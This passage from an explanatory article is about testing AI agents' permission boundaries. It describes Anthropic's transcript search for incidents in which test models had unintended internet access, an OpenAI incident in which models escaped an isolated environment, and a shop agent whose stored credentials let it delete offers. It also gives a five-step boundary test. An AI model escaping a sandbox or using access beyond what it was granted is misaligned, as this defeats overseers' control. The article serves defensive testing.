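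The first search of Anthropic's records was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents. This is fairly strong evidence that those transcripts contain no others as serious, but the search depended on a model to recognise what had gone wrong.

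Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now advises partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If the configuration is wrong, an instruction still makes sense, but a false claim may lead a model to misread what it finds.

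The shop's policy was wrong in a similar way. Anyone reading the alert agent's template would have concluded that the agent could not delete offers. A review of the agent's own database permissions would have supported that conclusion, because the password in the file belonged to the catalogue application. Logs would not have revealed the problem before that night either, because unused access leaves no entries.

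### Testing a boundary

The shop can find some of these discrepancies by making forbidden requests and checking that they fail. It should try them from inside the agent's environment, with every credential that the agent can reach. A basic test could work like this:

1. An engineer adds a dummy row to the `offers` table and sets up a server outside the company's network.
2. From the agent's environment, a test program makes a permitted request, such as reading a log, to confirm that the test itself works.
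3. The program tries to delete the dummy row through the database tool, from a script and through any remote tool server. It also tries to contact the outside server.
4. The engineer checks that the row is still in the table and that the outside server received nothing.
5. The engineer checks that the logs contain each refusal, with the right task and person.

The dummy row matters because the test will carry out the forbidden action if the boundary is broken. Checking the table and the outside server also matters, because an error message does not prove that nothing happened. A connection might time out after the database has deleted the row.

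Step 3 would have exposed the shop's problem if the test program had looked for stored passwords, as an agent might. An equally simple attempt to reach an outside server would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model under test inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. It asks that they do this under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. A capable model may find routes that no engineer thought to test.

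Passing the test proves only that the attempted requests failed when the engineer made them. Somebody may later add a tool server or widen a database role, so the operator should repeat the test after every change of this kind and at regular intervals. The test also can't rule out an unknown flaw. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, its models left an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Anthropic. A test that tried a list of forbidden requests would probably have passed in that environment until the models found the flaw.

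Tests of single requests also miss harm an agent can do through permitted requests, including harm that requires a combination of permissions. If the shop had deliberately allowed the alert agent to delete expired offers, every boundary test could have passed, and the script would still have deleted the current offers because its date was wrong.
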